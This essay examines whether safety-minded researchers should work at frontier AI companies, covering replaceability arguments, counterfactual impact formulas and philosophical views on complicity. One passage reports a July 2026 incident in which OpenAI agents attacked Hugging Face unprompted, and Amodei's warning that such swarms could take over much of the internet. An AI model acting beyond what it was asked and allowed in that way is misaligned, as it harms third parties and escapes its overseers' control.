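# The Ethics of Safety Researchers Working at Companies That Build Frontier AI

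## What choice does a safety-minded researcher face, and why is it disputed?

Some of the people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe work for the companies that build it. Many of them say they took the job because of this fear. They argue that somebody has to make these systems safer, and that people with access to them are best placed to do it. Others with the same fear think this is a serious mistake, and that a talented person who joins mostly helps the company build AI faster. By "catastrophe" both sides usually mean human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over events, though the word also covers lesser disasters such as an engineered epidemic. The dispute is several years old and continues. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned publicly from the AI company Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives", as Nolan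 reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns* (2026).

### Capability work and safety work

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. A single general model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about biology. To make one, a company gathers an enormous amount of text, code and images, then spends months using specialised chips to adjust the numbers inside a neural network (the model's "weights") until the network predicts that material well. The company then trains the model further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Staff test the model, and the company sells access to it, which helps pay for a bigger one.

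Capability work is work whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful or more useful. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want their careers to do good, addresses this choice in its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, revised August 2024). It thinks that training larger models on more data and computing power does the most to bring forward the systems it worries about, and that better designs and better data probably help too. It rates fine-tuning finished models as less important but not harmless, since better products attract investment. Sales and marketing jobs count for the same reason. It estimates that the overwhelming majority of jobs at a frontier developer speed up AI development.

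Safety work is meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment research (getting a model to pursue what its makers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), tests for dangerous abilities, rules for when the company may release a model, and security against theft of the model's weights.

Much work fits both descriptions. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People mark which of two answers from a model they prefer. Engineers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the first until its answers score well with the second. Most researchers regard this as an alignment technique, and it does make models easier to control. It also makes them far more pleasant to use, and 80,000 Hours concede that it has arguably sped up the whole field. Less famous work can also serve both purposes. Engineers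 can use a test that exposes a model's weakness at some task to decide what to improve, and a security engineer who prevents theft of a model's weights protects both public safety and the company's commercial lead.

A team's name doesn't settle which kind of work it does. That depends on the work's main effect, which people have to guess in advance. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research lowers the risk on balance even when it also speeds up AI, but admits that experts disagree sharply about which research has done so.

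### How worried people came to work there

Concern about AI and efforts to build it developed in the same circles. In December 2015 Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research laboratory whose declared aim was for advanced AI to benefit humanity. Dario Amodei, who entered the field in 2014 and was working on AI's risks by 2016, later led research there. In 2021 he and a group of former OpenAI colleagues founded Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei recalls a "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He decided that the size of the risk depends on how people build the technology, and that a careful company could succeed and lead its rivals to copy its precautions, which he calls a "race to the top".

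For the individual researcher, the attractions are more practical. A safety team inside a frontier developer can experiment on stronger models, with more computing power, than almost anyone outside. The essay *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* also lists colleagues who think carefully about the problem, training, prestige and very good pay, which can later fund riskier or less lucrative work.

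Career advice for safety-minded researchers has become more cautious. In June 2023, 80,000 Hours published the first version of its careers guide, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, which listed the chance to shape a company's approach from inside as an advantage. In spring 2024, some safety-focused employees resigned from OpenAI. The revised guide, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, came out that August. In a post introducing it, Koehler (2024) explained that events since the first version had made the organisation more concerned about these jobs. The revised guide still recommends some of them, but it now says that wanting to change the company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join.

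### What the companies' own leaders think

The heads of frontier developers have lately warned about the dangers of their own product, while leaders in most industries with a harmful product play the harm down. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, told the United Nations Security Council that poorly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Altman, who runs OpenAI, told the same meeting: "We could lose control of the future to AI." Both asked governments to impose safeguards (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

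Amodei had been more specific earlier that month. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision) attacked another company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. The damage was small, but Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a more capable swarm with similar faults could have done "catastrophic damage", and that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

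Applicants have to decide how much weight to give insiders' warnings about AI. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, report the suspicion that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that suits established firms. But after months of talking to dozens of insiders, who sounded more and more frightened, the journalists think it reckless to dismiss them. The warnings could be both sincere and good for business. Amodei's claim is also conditional, since he believes careful choices can make the risks very small.

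The sincerity of chief executives matters less to the ethics of taking the job than one might expect, though, because the researcher already believes the danger is real. But since the executives have spoken publicly about the danger, the researcher can't claim, as employees of harmful companies often could, that nobody in charge told them.

### Three questions

People who argue about whether to join often run together three questions:

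1. Does the company do more harm than good?
2. Does this person's work there do more good than harm?
3. Is it permissible to take part, even if the work does good?

We judge a company by comparing the world as it is with a world without the company, but we judge an employee's counterfactual effect by comparing it with a world in which the company exists without that employee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, but would have added 2.1 without its security team. The team has made the world safer, even though the company has made it more dangerous overall. Conversely, a company that lowers the overall risk might employ an engineer who raises it by finding a much cheaper way to train powerful models, because the method might then spread to careless rivals.

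Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025, thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, though with less confidence than he would like. He treats the ethics of working there as a separate question, and thinks a safety researcher could rightly do so even if the company did not do more good than harm.

It is harder to quantify whether taking part is permissible. A bookkeeper might take a job at a firm she knows is defrauding pensioners. She does the job properly and occasionally protects a small account, so a few people keep savings they would otherwise have lost, and nobody is worse off because she works there. Many people would still say she shouldn't keep the books for a fraud. Others would say that the opinions of the pensioners she helped should carry more weight.

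What divides them is partly a dispute about moral theory. Consequentialism, in its simplest form, is the view that the right act is the one with the best results for everyone it affects. On that view permission isn't a separate matter. If joining has better results than anything else the researcher could do, she should join. (The comparison with her alternatives matters here. A safety job that does a little good is still the wrong choice for someone who would do much more at a university or a government institute.)

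A constraint is a moral rule that forbids an act even when the act would have better results. Participants in the AI debate usually call it a "deontological bar", after deontology, the branch of ethics concerned with duties. *What Deontological Bars?*, an essay on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of assassinating a bad but elected leader. Someone who expects the killing to save lives is probably wrong. Even if he is right, far more people believe they can make such forecasts than really can, so bad forecasters would also use any exception made for good ones. Some campaigners for a halt to AI development suspect that a similar bar forbids supporting any AI company. The essay ends up doubting this, but acknowledges that it cannot say where such bars come from.

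Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that others principally commit. A getaway driver who never enters the bank still shares the blame for the robbery. How much he shares plausibly depends on what he knew, how much his help mattered and whether he wanted the robbery to succeed. A safety researcher can be complicit only if her employer is doing something wrong, which is a separate question from whether it does more harm than good. One might think, for instance, that a company wrongs people simply by risking their lives without their consent, even if the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms.

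### The main positions

The bluntest advice to safety-minded researchers is not to join frontier AI companies, or to leave if they already work at one. Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped make modern AI possible, published an open letter in October 2026 under the heading "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". He grants that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, and he says he isn't passing judgement on those who remain. But he thinks safety efforts inside the companies aren't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflict with the aim of releasing the next model. His argument is mainly about consequences, though he comes closer to the language of complicity when he asks readers whether they want to be part of such an effort at all. He also has a stake in their answer, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safe AI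 and wants to hire researchers like the ones he is addressing.

A second group would allow only safety work. 80,000 Hours comes close to this view, with a rule of thumb against work whose primary effect is to speed up the arrival of AI powerful enough to transform society. It doesn't treat the rule as absolute, partly because a slowdown now could make later progress more abrupt. The world's stock of chips would keep growing in the meantime, and developers could then use all of it at once. Others reject any such exception until somebody has a plan to make the technology safe. Both versions of the rule require somebody to decide whether a piece of work is allowed, which is hard for work like human feedback training.

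For others, what matters most is which company they would work for. Carlsmith is more comfortable at Anthropic than he would be at some of its competitors. If one developer is much more careful than the rest, helping it succeed might lower the risk, and even a job in sales or capability research there could be worth doing. But Amodei himself acknowledges that a company at the front of the field, while better able to pull its rivals towards good practice, also accelerates the field. An applicant has to judge which effect is larger, mostly from outside the company.

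The most permissive position is that worried people should take or keep any job that gives them influence. The online plea *Do you work at an AI lab?* urges everyone at these companies to quit. One person who replied puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 50%, but still advises even capability researchers to stay. This person argues that the researchers' replacements would probably be almost as good at the work and care much less about the danger, and that each departure would leave the company with one fewer person ready to push for a pause when the time came. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* (2026) gives a different reason to stay: skilled AI researchers are so scarce that a dozen of them could force a company to negotiate by threatening to quit.

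These two arguments are in tension. If the company can easily find someone almost as good, a threat to leave should have little effect. If it can't, a capability researcher who stays is contributing something the company would otherwise lack.

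## If someone else would take the job, how much difference does taking it make?

How much good or harm a researcher does by working at a frontier developer depends partly on the factual question of whether the developer could easily replace her if she left or refused to join.

According to the replacement argument, taking a harmful job does little or no harm because someone else would have taken it. People also use the argument to decide whether they would be to blame, which is a different question. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist who learns that a more eager man will take a job making weapons if he refuses it. Someone could believe that refusing would make things no better and still think the chemist should refuse. But even apart from the question of blame, the argument is often wrong about the effects of taking the job.

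### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. The difference a person makes by taking a job is the gap between what happens if she takes it and what would have happened otherwise.
2. If she turned the job down, the employer would hire somebody else.
3. That person would do much the same work, almost as well.
4. So her work in the job makes almost no difference, for good or ill.
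5. The job also gives her things, such as a high salary, that she would use for good and the other person wouldn't.
6. So taking the job does more good than harm.

Steps 2 and 3 are claims about a labour market, and most of the trouble starts there.

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a graduate, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity in a poor country. Charity jobs attract many applicants, so if she turns this one down, someone else will get it and might save nine. Taking the job would then save only one additional life a week, although Sophie would personally save ten.

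MacAskill then applies the same subtraction to jobs that do harm. Sophie could become an engineer at a petrochemical company and give away much of her salary. If she refuses, another engineer will fill the post, and the company will emit as much carbon dioxide as it would have with her, or perhaps more, since her replacement cares less about the climate. Carbon dioxide harms everyone slightly, whoever emits it. So taking the job leaves nobody worse off and helps the people her donations reach. MacAskill thinks the world's poorest people would ask her to take the job if they understood all this.

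For MacAskill, it matters whether the same people would be harmed whoever took the job. A trader who speculates on wheat may do no more harm in total than her replacement, but she will make different trades and so hurt some people who would otherwise have been safe. He thinks she therefore needs a stronger justification for taking the job. She must either do less harm than her replacement would, or do far more good with the money she earns than harm with her trades. AI looks more like petrochemicals, where the victims are the same either way. An AI catastrophe, at least in its worst form, would harm everyone, whichever engineer had helped build the system.

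But the argument is weaker for AI than for petrochemicals. MacAskill finds it unlikely that the petrochemical company would emit more because it hired Sophie rather than someone else, which is plausible when output depends on wells, refineries and the demand for fuel. A better capability researcher, however, produces better ideas and code, and an AI company makes her an offer because it expects her to push its models further than the next candidate would.

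MacAskill's real-life example avoids this problem. Oskar Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, used the money to save 1,200 Jews, and deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. To use the same defence, a capability researcher hired for her skill would have to do her job badly on purpose, perhaps for years.

MacAskill is also more cautious than Sophie's example suggests. He warns in a footnote that the real effects of replacement can be considerably more complex. When he estimates how much more good a typical graduate could do by donating than by working for a charity, he assumes that half of the benefit of her charity job would have happened without her, not nine tenths as in Sophie's example. And he refuses to defend what he calls reprehensible careers, such as hit man or concentration camp guard, however much the person might donate.

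80,000 Hours was less careful in its early days. Its *Just what is making a difference* said that most people would make "almost zero" difference in a competitive "ethical" career, with an exception for those with particularly special talents. 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect* assumed for the sake of argument that investment banking is pretty bad, and asked whether becoming a banker is therefore bad too.

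### What 80,000 Hours took back

80,000 Hours corrected this argument in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). Benjamin Todd, one of the organisation's founders, still accepted step 1, but he thought it was a mistake to go from "less than it looks" to "almost nothing". If a job's true effect is half its apparent effect, a job that looks very harmful still does a lot of harm.

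Todd gave three reasons to think that the discount for replaceability might be small. The employer might not find anyone else at the same salary. The person who gets the offer is the top candidate, and could be much better than the runner-up. And the runner-up will do something else instead, which has its own effects. Todd added that a harmful job can damage a person's character and reputation and encourage others to follow, even if someone else would have taken the job.

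80,000 Hours apologised for sometimes presenting a "misleadingly simple view", for using it as a partial defence of harmful jobs, and for being slow to correct readers who misused the idea. But Todd's main regret was that some people might have wrongly concluded that they would be useless in good jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours itself.

80,000 Hours now reasons about AI in the same way. Its guide to frontier AI jobs considers the claim that taking a slightly harmful job makes no real difference because so many other people are applying. It replies that, although hiring rounds are imperfect, an offer is still evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next person. If the work is harmful, the offer is therefore evidence that the applicant would do more harm than the next person.

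### A fuller calculation

Todd's reasons fit into a formula that corrects the simple subtraction:

Net effect = V(me) − p × V(replacement) + p × R − A

V(me) is the value of everything the applicant would do in the post, and is negative if she would do more harm than good. V(replacement) is the value of what the next candidate would do there. The chance that the company would fill the post without her is p. R is the value of what the next candidate would do elsewhere if she took the post. It is multiplied by p because she displaces someone only if the company would otherwise have filled the post. A is the value of the best thing she could do instead of taking the job.

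Here are two cases, with invented numbers in arbitrary units.

| | Capability post | Safety post |
|---|---|---|
| V(me) | −10 | +5 |
| V(replacement) | −9 | +4 |
| p | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| R | −4 | +3 |
| A | +2 | +2 |
| Simple argument: V(me) − V(replacement) | −1 | +1 |
| Full formula | −7.5 | +2.1 |

On the simple argument, the capability researcher does 1 unit of harm. But there is a one in ten chance that the post would have stayed empty without her, which adds 0.9. There is a nine in ten chance that she displaced the runner-up, who then does 4 units of harm in a somewhat less harmful job at another AI company, which adds 3.6. She also gave up a job in which she would have done 2 units of good, which brings the total to 7.5 units of harm.

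The safety researcher seems to do little good by taking the job under the simple argument. She does more under the full formula, mainly because the person she beat to the job does decent safety work elsewhere. Taking the job would still be a mistake if she could do more than 4.1 units of good at a university or a government institute.

R can make the replacement argument irrelevant. Suppose the displaced capability researcher does the same work for a rival, so that R is −9 as well. The two terms containing p then cancel, and it no longer matters how easily the company could have filled the post. The applicant has added a whole capability researcher to the field, and the net effect is −10 − 2, or −12. This seems realistic, because someone who narrowly misses a job at one frontier developer has skills that the others want.

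The simple argument also fails when the researcher is slightly more careful than her replacement. Suppose a cautious capability researcher would do 8 units of harm where the other candidate would do 9. The simple argument gives her a net effect of +1, but the full formula gives −5.5. Donations might in principle make up the difference, and 80,000 Hours still thinks that a donor is hard to replace, since so few people give away 30% of their income. But in the original case, her donations would have to be worth 7.5 units to offset the harm, compared with 1 unit under the simple argument.

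Replaceability reduces the good done by taking a safety job, just as it reduces the harm done by taking a capability job. Without R and A, the capability researcher's −10 becomes −1.9, and the safety researcher's +5 becomes +1.4. An applicant who reassures herself that anyone could do the harmful parts of her job, but counts every result of her safety work as her own, is discounting only the harm. This is most tempting in jobs that involve both kinds of work.

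R is further complicated because the displaced candidate usually displaces someone too. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, called this the Iteration Effect and argued that a proper analysis has to consider every step in the chain. The runner-up at one AI company takes a job at a second, whose own runner-up goes to a third, and so on. Eventually, either someone leaves AI for another kind of work or the field grows by one person. No applicant can trace this chain person by person, but economics offers a way to estimate where it ends on average.

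### How hard is it to replace an AI researcher?

80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* examines how many extra jobs of a given kind result when one more person is willing to do that work. In the textbook model of supply and demand, the number is between zero and one. The newcomer lowers pay very slightly, which leads employers to hire a little more and some of the people who would have done this work to do something else.

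The split depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand, e_d, is the percentage by which employers increase hiring when pay falls by 1%. The elasticity of supply, e_s, is the percentage by which the number of willing workers shrinks when pay falls by 1%. (Both are sizes, with the signs dropped.) The newcomer then raises employment by

e_d / (e_d + e_s)

In a hypothetical field of 10,000 researchers who each earn $300,000 a year, with a demand elasticity (e_d) of 1 and a supply elasticity (e_s) of 0.5, pay has to fall by one part in 15,000, or $20 a year, to absorb one more researcher. At the lower salary, employers want two thirds of a researcher more and one third of a researcher leaves for other work, so the field grows by two thirds of a researcher.

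An employer can't hire two thirds of a person, and no company revises its plans over 20 dollars, so 80,000 Hours treats the fraction as an average. Most new arrivals change nothing, but occasionally one leads an employer to create a post, and nobody can tell in advance which one will.

If one third of a researcher leaves the field for harmless work, the result in the capability case is worse than before. With the other invented values unchanged, the applicant does 10 units of harm, the partial departure prevents 3, and giving up her alternative loses 2 units of good, for a total of −9. This calculation follows the chain to its end, so it replaces the earlier guesses about p and R, and applying both discounts to the same job would count replacement twice.

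The ratio shows why scarce talent is hard to replace. If few people can do the work at any salary, supply hardly responds to pay. With e_s at 0.1 and e_d still at 1, a newcomer adds about nine tenths of a worker. If many people could easily switch into the field, so that e_s is 3, she adds a quarter of a worker. 80,000 Hours thinks banking and consultancy are closer to this second case, because people there can readily move to other work. Where a regulator fixes the number of places, as with British medical training, a newcomer doesn't increase the number of workers.

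However, the answer depends on which side of the market responds more to pay, not on scarcity alone. Companies that depend on expert knowledge can't easily replace their experts with machinery, so their demand may not respond much to pay either. If both elasticities fall to a fifth of their original values, to 0.2 and 0.1, the answer is two thirds again.

Some economists have tried to measure this for other professions, but their estimates vary widely. 80,000 Hours cites two studies of how the supply of nurses to an individual hospital responds to pay. One put the elasticity between 1.3 and 3.8, and the other put it at 0.1. If the elasticity of demand is 1, each additional nurse willing to take a job would raise the number of nurses employed by somewhere between 0.2 and 0.9. An AI researcher is unlikely to find a better estimate for her own job market.

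Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* uses the same ratio, but for the share of the gains that goes to applicants. Kuhn has a different reason to expect a large effect. He thinks many firms, such as the trading firm Jane Street, don't have a fixed number of posts and hire everyone who is good enough as fast as they can find them. Someone who joins such a firm doesn't take the job from anyone else, and if she had refused, the firm would have had one fewer employee. He admits that his evidence is highly anecdotal.

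In a comment under Kuhn's essay, Todd estimated that one extra worker creates 0.2 to 0.8 jobs in ordinary markets, and added that most fields have diminishing returns, so the thousandth doctor achieves less than the tenth. Another commenter, Paul, asked where the standard of "good enough" comes from. Firms will slowly raise that standard if more strong candidates enter finance, and lower it if some leave. So over some years, even a firm that seems to hire without limit might fit the textbook model fairly closely. That adjustment may come too late to matter, though, if dangerous AI systems arrive within a few years.

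The evidence about AI companies themselves is indirect. In August 2024, 80,000 Hours took the companies' high salaries and fast hiring as signs that a shortage of talent was holding them back. High pay alone wouldn't show this, because licensed professions also pay well, partly because the number of places is limited, and a newcomer to one of them takes a place that someone else wanted. But a company with a fixed number of posts has no reason to hire fast. Rapid hiring at high salaries suggests that these companies would employ more people if they could find them, and that a person who refuses a job may well not be replaced.

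The same scarcity makes safety staff more valuable. 80,000 Hours describes some safety, policy and security jobs at these companies as very hard to fill, because they require great skill, sometimes many years of experience, and a detailed understanding of the risks. A job can be hard to fill even if many people apply, since most of them may be unsuitable. Someone with an offer can get better evidence about her own case by asking the employer what it would do if she said no, as 80,000 Hours suggests. If the manager would leave the post open for a year, p is low.

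### "Better me than the alternative"

Some applicants accept that the work is harmful but still think they should be the ones to do it. An engineer might reason that she is about as good as the other candidates and more worried about safety, so the company will be slightly better with her in it. One critic, who advises every software engineer who asks against taking these jobs, points out that this reasoning assumes that she is no better at advancing AI than her replacement would be, that her work will make a real difference to safety, and that she could do nothing more useful outside the company. People who make the last assumption usually think that attempts to change government policy are doomed.

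The critic grants that the first assumption may be true, but wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on it. The job offer is some evidence against it. The two assumptions are also hard to combine, because the engineer has to be ordinary at the work the company tested her for and unusually effective at something it may not have tested. Such people could exist, but an applicant should be suspicious if she concludes that she is one. Whether safety work inside these companies achieves much is a large question with its own evidence.

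The third assumption is about A, the value of her best alternative. The critic calls it an unforced error to write policy off, since many policymakers say in private that they are worried, much of the American public supports regulation, and a crisis can change politics quickly. The assumption is weak even for someone less hopeful than the critic. The engineer expects only a small benefit from being in the post instead of someone else, so to justify taking it, she needs to show that her work outside would achieve even less. Even if policy will probably fail, a small chance of helping to pass a good law could be worth more than the benefit of having a slightly more careful engineer in the post.

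People who have refused these jobs disagree about what refusing achieved. One machine-learning expert gave up capability work roughly ten years ago and has since found the effect almost impossible to estimate. The expert had several good ideas years before the field took them up, but might have executed them badly or spent the time on worse ones. Just sitting at OpenAI's lunch table and asking good questions might have sped the company up by 2%. The expert thinks hundreds of others might have stayed away for similar reasons, but the companies might have wanted to hire only ten of them.

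Others in the same online discussion replied that small groups, often working on something unfashionable, made many of the breakthroughs. They gave the example of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. If he had done something else, somebody might have had the same idea a month later or years later. The counterfactual effect of a discovery is the length of that delay. OpenAI's o1 model, released in 2024, suggests that the delay can be substantial even when many researchers are considering the same idea. Many had been thinking about using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, but on this account the rest of the industry invested heavily in it only after OpenAI demonstrated it.

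These examples help an ordinary applicant decide less than one might expect. Suppose one hire in a thousand changes the course of the field. If the applicant and the runner-up are equally likely to be that hire, her taking the job instead of him doesn't change the odds. It does change them if she already has a promising idea that nobody else takes seriously, because she then has the least reason of anyone to think that someone else would do the same work.

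### One refusal and many

So far the calculation has covered one person's decision and held everyone else's fixed. The result can be very different when many people refuse together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has 100 posts and 110 people are qualified to fill them. The company can still fill every post if ten people refuse, but if fifty refuse, only sixty remain and forty posts stay empty. This happens even though the company would have replaced any one of the fifty if she alone had refused.

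A real company would respond by raising pay, lowering its standards or recruiting from other industries, so fewer than forty posts would stay empty. Those responses would cost money or reduce quality, and they would get harder as more people refused. An estimate of p based on one vacancy is therefore a poor guide to what a large group could do.

For small changes in a market, 80,000 Hours suggests counting each person's effect as an average share of the joint effect. If one worker has no visible effect but a thousand do, each can expect to have a thousandth of their combined effect. In the example above, each of the fifty refusers would count four fifths of an empty post as her own effect. But the average is misleading for someone who knows roughly how many others will refuse. She should expect her refusal to empty no post if she thinks she will be the only one refusing, and a whole post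 if ten others have already refused.

This creates a problem for anyone who gives career advice to a large audience. *Debate between 80,000 hours and a socialist* includes the complaint that advice can be sound for an individual but irresponsible when given to everyone. The example is political activism, which needs a dedicated core of people. One person who leaves for a well-paid career might do more good with her donations, but the movement can't succeed if the whole core leaves. Similarly, if an adviser tells every worried engineer that refusing a job would be futile, fewer of them will refuse, and each refusal will have less effect.

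A conditional promise would partly solve this problem. Fifty people could each agree to refuse or resign only once the other forty-nine had signed. Nobody would then give up a job for nothing, and the company would lose all fifty at once. The union that Astral Codex Ten proposes relies on the same principle, and it could be much smaller if its members were hard enough to replace. The organisers would still have to find people who are both worried and hard to replace, and stop those who had signed from accepting better offers.

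A more serious difficulty is that if everyone refuses to work for one company, customers and investors can move to a rival, which may be less careful. One participant in the online dispute guessed that powerful AI would arrive five to ten years later if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stopped, because nobody else was pursuing it as effectively. That guess depends on the rest of the industry staying well behind. Another doubted that the other companies would be much affected if Anthropic alone stopped. The reply was that if a company gave up billions of dollars for fear of causing human extinction, many people would become more scared, including some of its rivals' employees and those employees' friends. A public mass refusal might have a similar but weaker effect, but an engineer quietly declining an offer wouldn't.

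## Does it excuse a person that someone else would have done the same?

Suppose an applicant knows for certain that if she refuses a job, the runner-up will start just as soon and do the same work equally well. Her refusal would then change nothing about what the company builds. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether someone in her position is still responsible for her part in it, and some of their best-known examples involve weapons.

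### George and his convictions

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), his book with J. J. C. Smart, Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. Poor health limits the jobs he could do. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on anyway, and that the job will go to someone without George's scruples, who would push the research along faster.

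Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that judges results by everyone's total well-being. Williams reads it as implying that George should accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams thought many people would doubt that this was right. He did not claim that a decent person must always refuse to take part in something terrible. In a companion case, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting one himself. Williams was readier to accept the utilitarian answer here, that Jim should shoot, but he did not call it obvious.

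Pomona College's lecture notes *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) separate his two objections. One is about what he called negative responsibility. If only results matter, a person is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, so George would have to answer for the other man's weapons as he would for his own.

The other complaint is about integrity, by which Williams means acting from the commitments one has built one's life around. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of his work as an attempt to stop moral theory from alienating people from their deepest values and projects. George's opposition to these weapons is such a commitment. A utilitarian counts it as one preference among many and overrides it whenever taking the job would have better consequences overall. Whether George should spend his working life on nerve agents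 then depends on how eagerly a stranger would do the same work.

A utilitarian might try to reach the opposite answer by including less direct effects, such as George's misery in the job or the bad example he would set. Williams didn't think this helped. If taking the job is right, then George's guilt is irrational by utilitarian standards, and it would be odd to let an irrational feeling decide the matter. The example George sets counts only if other people would see and follow it.

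Consequentialists can reasonably reply that the people killed by the extra weapons wouldn't care who made them, and that George's refusal protects his idea of himself at their expense. We also can't use integrity to decide which commitments deserve protection, since an enthusiast for nerve gas would show just as much integrity by refusing a job in disarmament. If George is committed to there being fewer chemical weapons, he should take the job and work slowly. Taking it betrays his commitment only if he is committed to not making the weapons himself. Many people have commitments of that kind, and it isn't obviously vain to have them, but keeping them can leave others worse off.

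An engineer who believes nobody should be training larger models, but joins a team that trains them, is in George's position. An interpretability researcher with the same belief mostly isn't, because she would spend her days on work she thinks worth doing, and her objection is to her employer's other activities. Williams's argument therefore gives her much less reason to refuse the job. The argument also mainly explains why someone might refuse, which is a separate question from whether others could blame George for accepting.

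### One bean from every plate

Glover (1975) discussed the excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He observed that most people don't take "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously, but that anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences will find it hard to refute. He also noted that people tend to confuse it with related arguments, such as the thought that one's own contribution is too small to matter.

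Glover answers that thought with a story about bandits. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred tribesmen are about to eat lunch. Each bandit takes one man's plate of baked beans, so each has harmed someone. The next week the bandits have scruples about this, so each takes a single bean from every plate instead. The tribesmen lose their lunch again, but because nobody can notice the loss of one bean, the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", as Glover puts it in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013).

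Glover concludes that if it takes a hundred acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. Each bandit took a hundred beans in both weeks, so he did the same harm in both.

Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) stresses that the beans involve a discrimination threshold, a point below which people can't detect a real difference. An absolute threshold is a point below which nothing happens, as with votes in an election. Either could apply to AI. If each improvement in a model's abilities makes a catastrophe slightly more likely, the engineers resemble the bandits. If the danger begins only at a particular level of ability, most improvements may be harmless while a few may do great harm.

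But Glover's bandit example doesn't settle the case where a replacement is certain. In the second raid, each bandit takes beans that would otherwise have stayed on the plates. If a spare bandit were ready to step in for anyone who dropped out, the tribesmen would lose their lunch whatever any one bandit did. Glover's principle divides the harm among the bandits who took part, but it doesn't explain why any one of them should have refused to.

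He also worried that many people who came to believe the excuse would use bad versions of it to rationalise terrible behaviour. A strict consequentialist might therefore want to keep even the sound versions secret, which is an uncomfortable recommendation for a moral theory. 80,000 Hours faced a mild form of this problem when it had to correct readers who misused its early articles on replaceability.

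Fairness may also matter even when it makes no difference to results. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) argues against Glover that someone who doesn't do his part can be acting unfairly even if nobody has to work harder because of it. Suppose fifty researchers have promised each other to refuse a company's offers, and one of them takes a post that a stranger would have filled anyway. She has treated the other forty-nine badly, even if she has left the world no worse.

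### Harm that people do together

"Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), discusses puzzles like these. Two of the mistakes have opposite implications for whether being replaceable excuses a person.

One mistake is to credit each person with a share of what a group achieves. In Parfit's example, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform, where their weight raises a lift. One of the four could instead save ten other people on her own, and a fifth person is ready to take her place. If she credits herself with a quarter of the rescue, she will think she is saving twenty-five people and stay on the platform, and the ten others will die needlessly. Parfit thinks she should go, because the fifth person would do the same job.

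The opposite mistake is to look only at the effects of a single act. Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, so if we count only what each gunman changed, neither harmed him. Parfit replies that an act which makes no difference alone can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. To decide whose acts belong in the set, he looks for the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. That group includes both gunmen but not a third man shooting at a tree nearby.

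Unlike the two gunmen, George's rival is only willing to act. If George takes the job, the smallest group whose members could have prevented the weapons by refusing includes the rival, even though he has so far done nothing. Parfit's principle works better for George and his colleagues, as long as the laboratory couldn't replace all of them at once.

That condition is realistic in AI, where a company would struggle to replace its whole pretraining team (the people who run the first and largest stage of a model's training). If the work is seriously harmful, then on Parfit's view each member may be acting wrongly, even though someone else would have done that member's job.

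Kagan (2011) tried to solve the puzzle without appealing to groups. Lawford-Smith's *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?* describes his solution as relying on triggers. If a shop reorders shirts after every hundredth sale, most purchases change nothing, but any purchase might be the hundredth, and the buyer should take that chance into account. This reasoning helps with ordinary vacancies, where the company might fail to find anyone else, but not when replacement is certain, because the chance of making a difference is then zero.

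### Kutz on taking part

Christopher Kutz thinks it is a mistake to look for the difference an individual made. His argument in *Complicity* (2000) starts from the observation that the worst harms of modern life are collective and that individuals rarely affect whether they happen. If people are responsible only for their own effects, nobody is responsible for these harms, because a group consists only of individuals.

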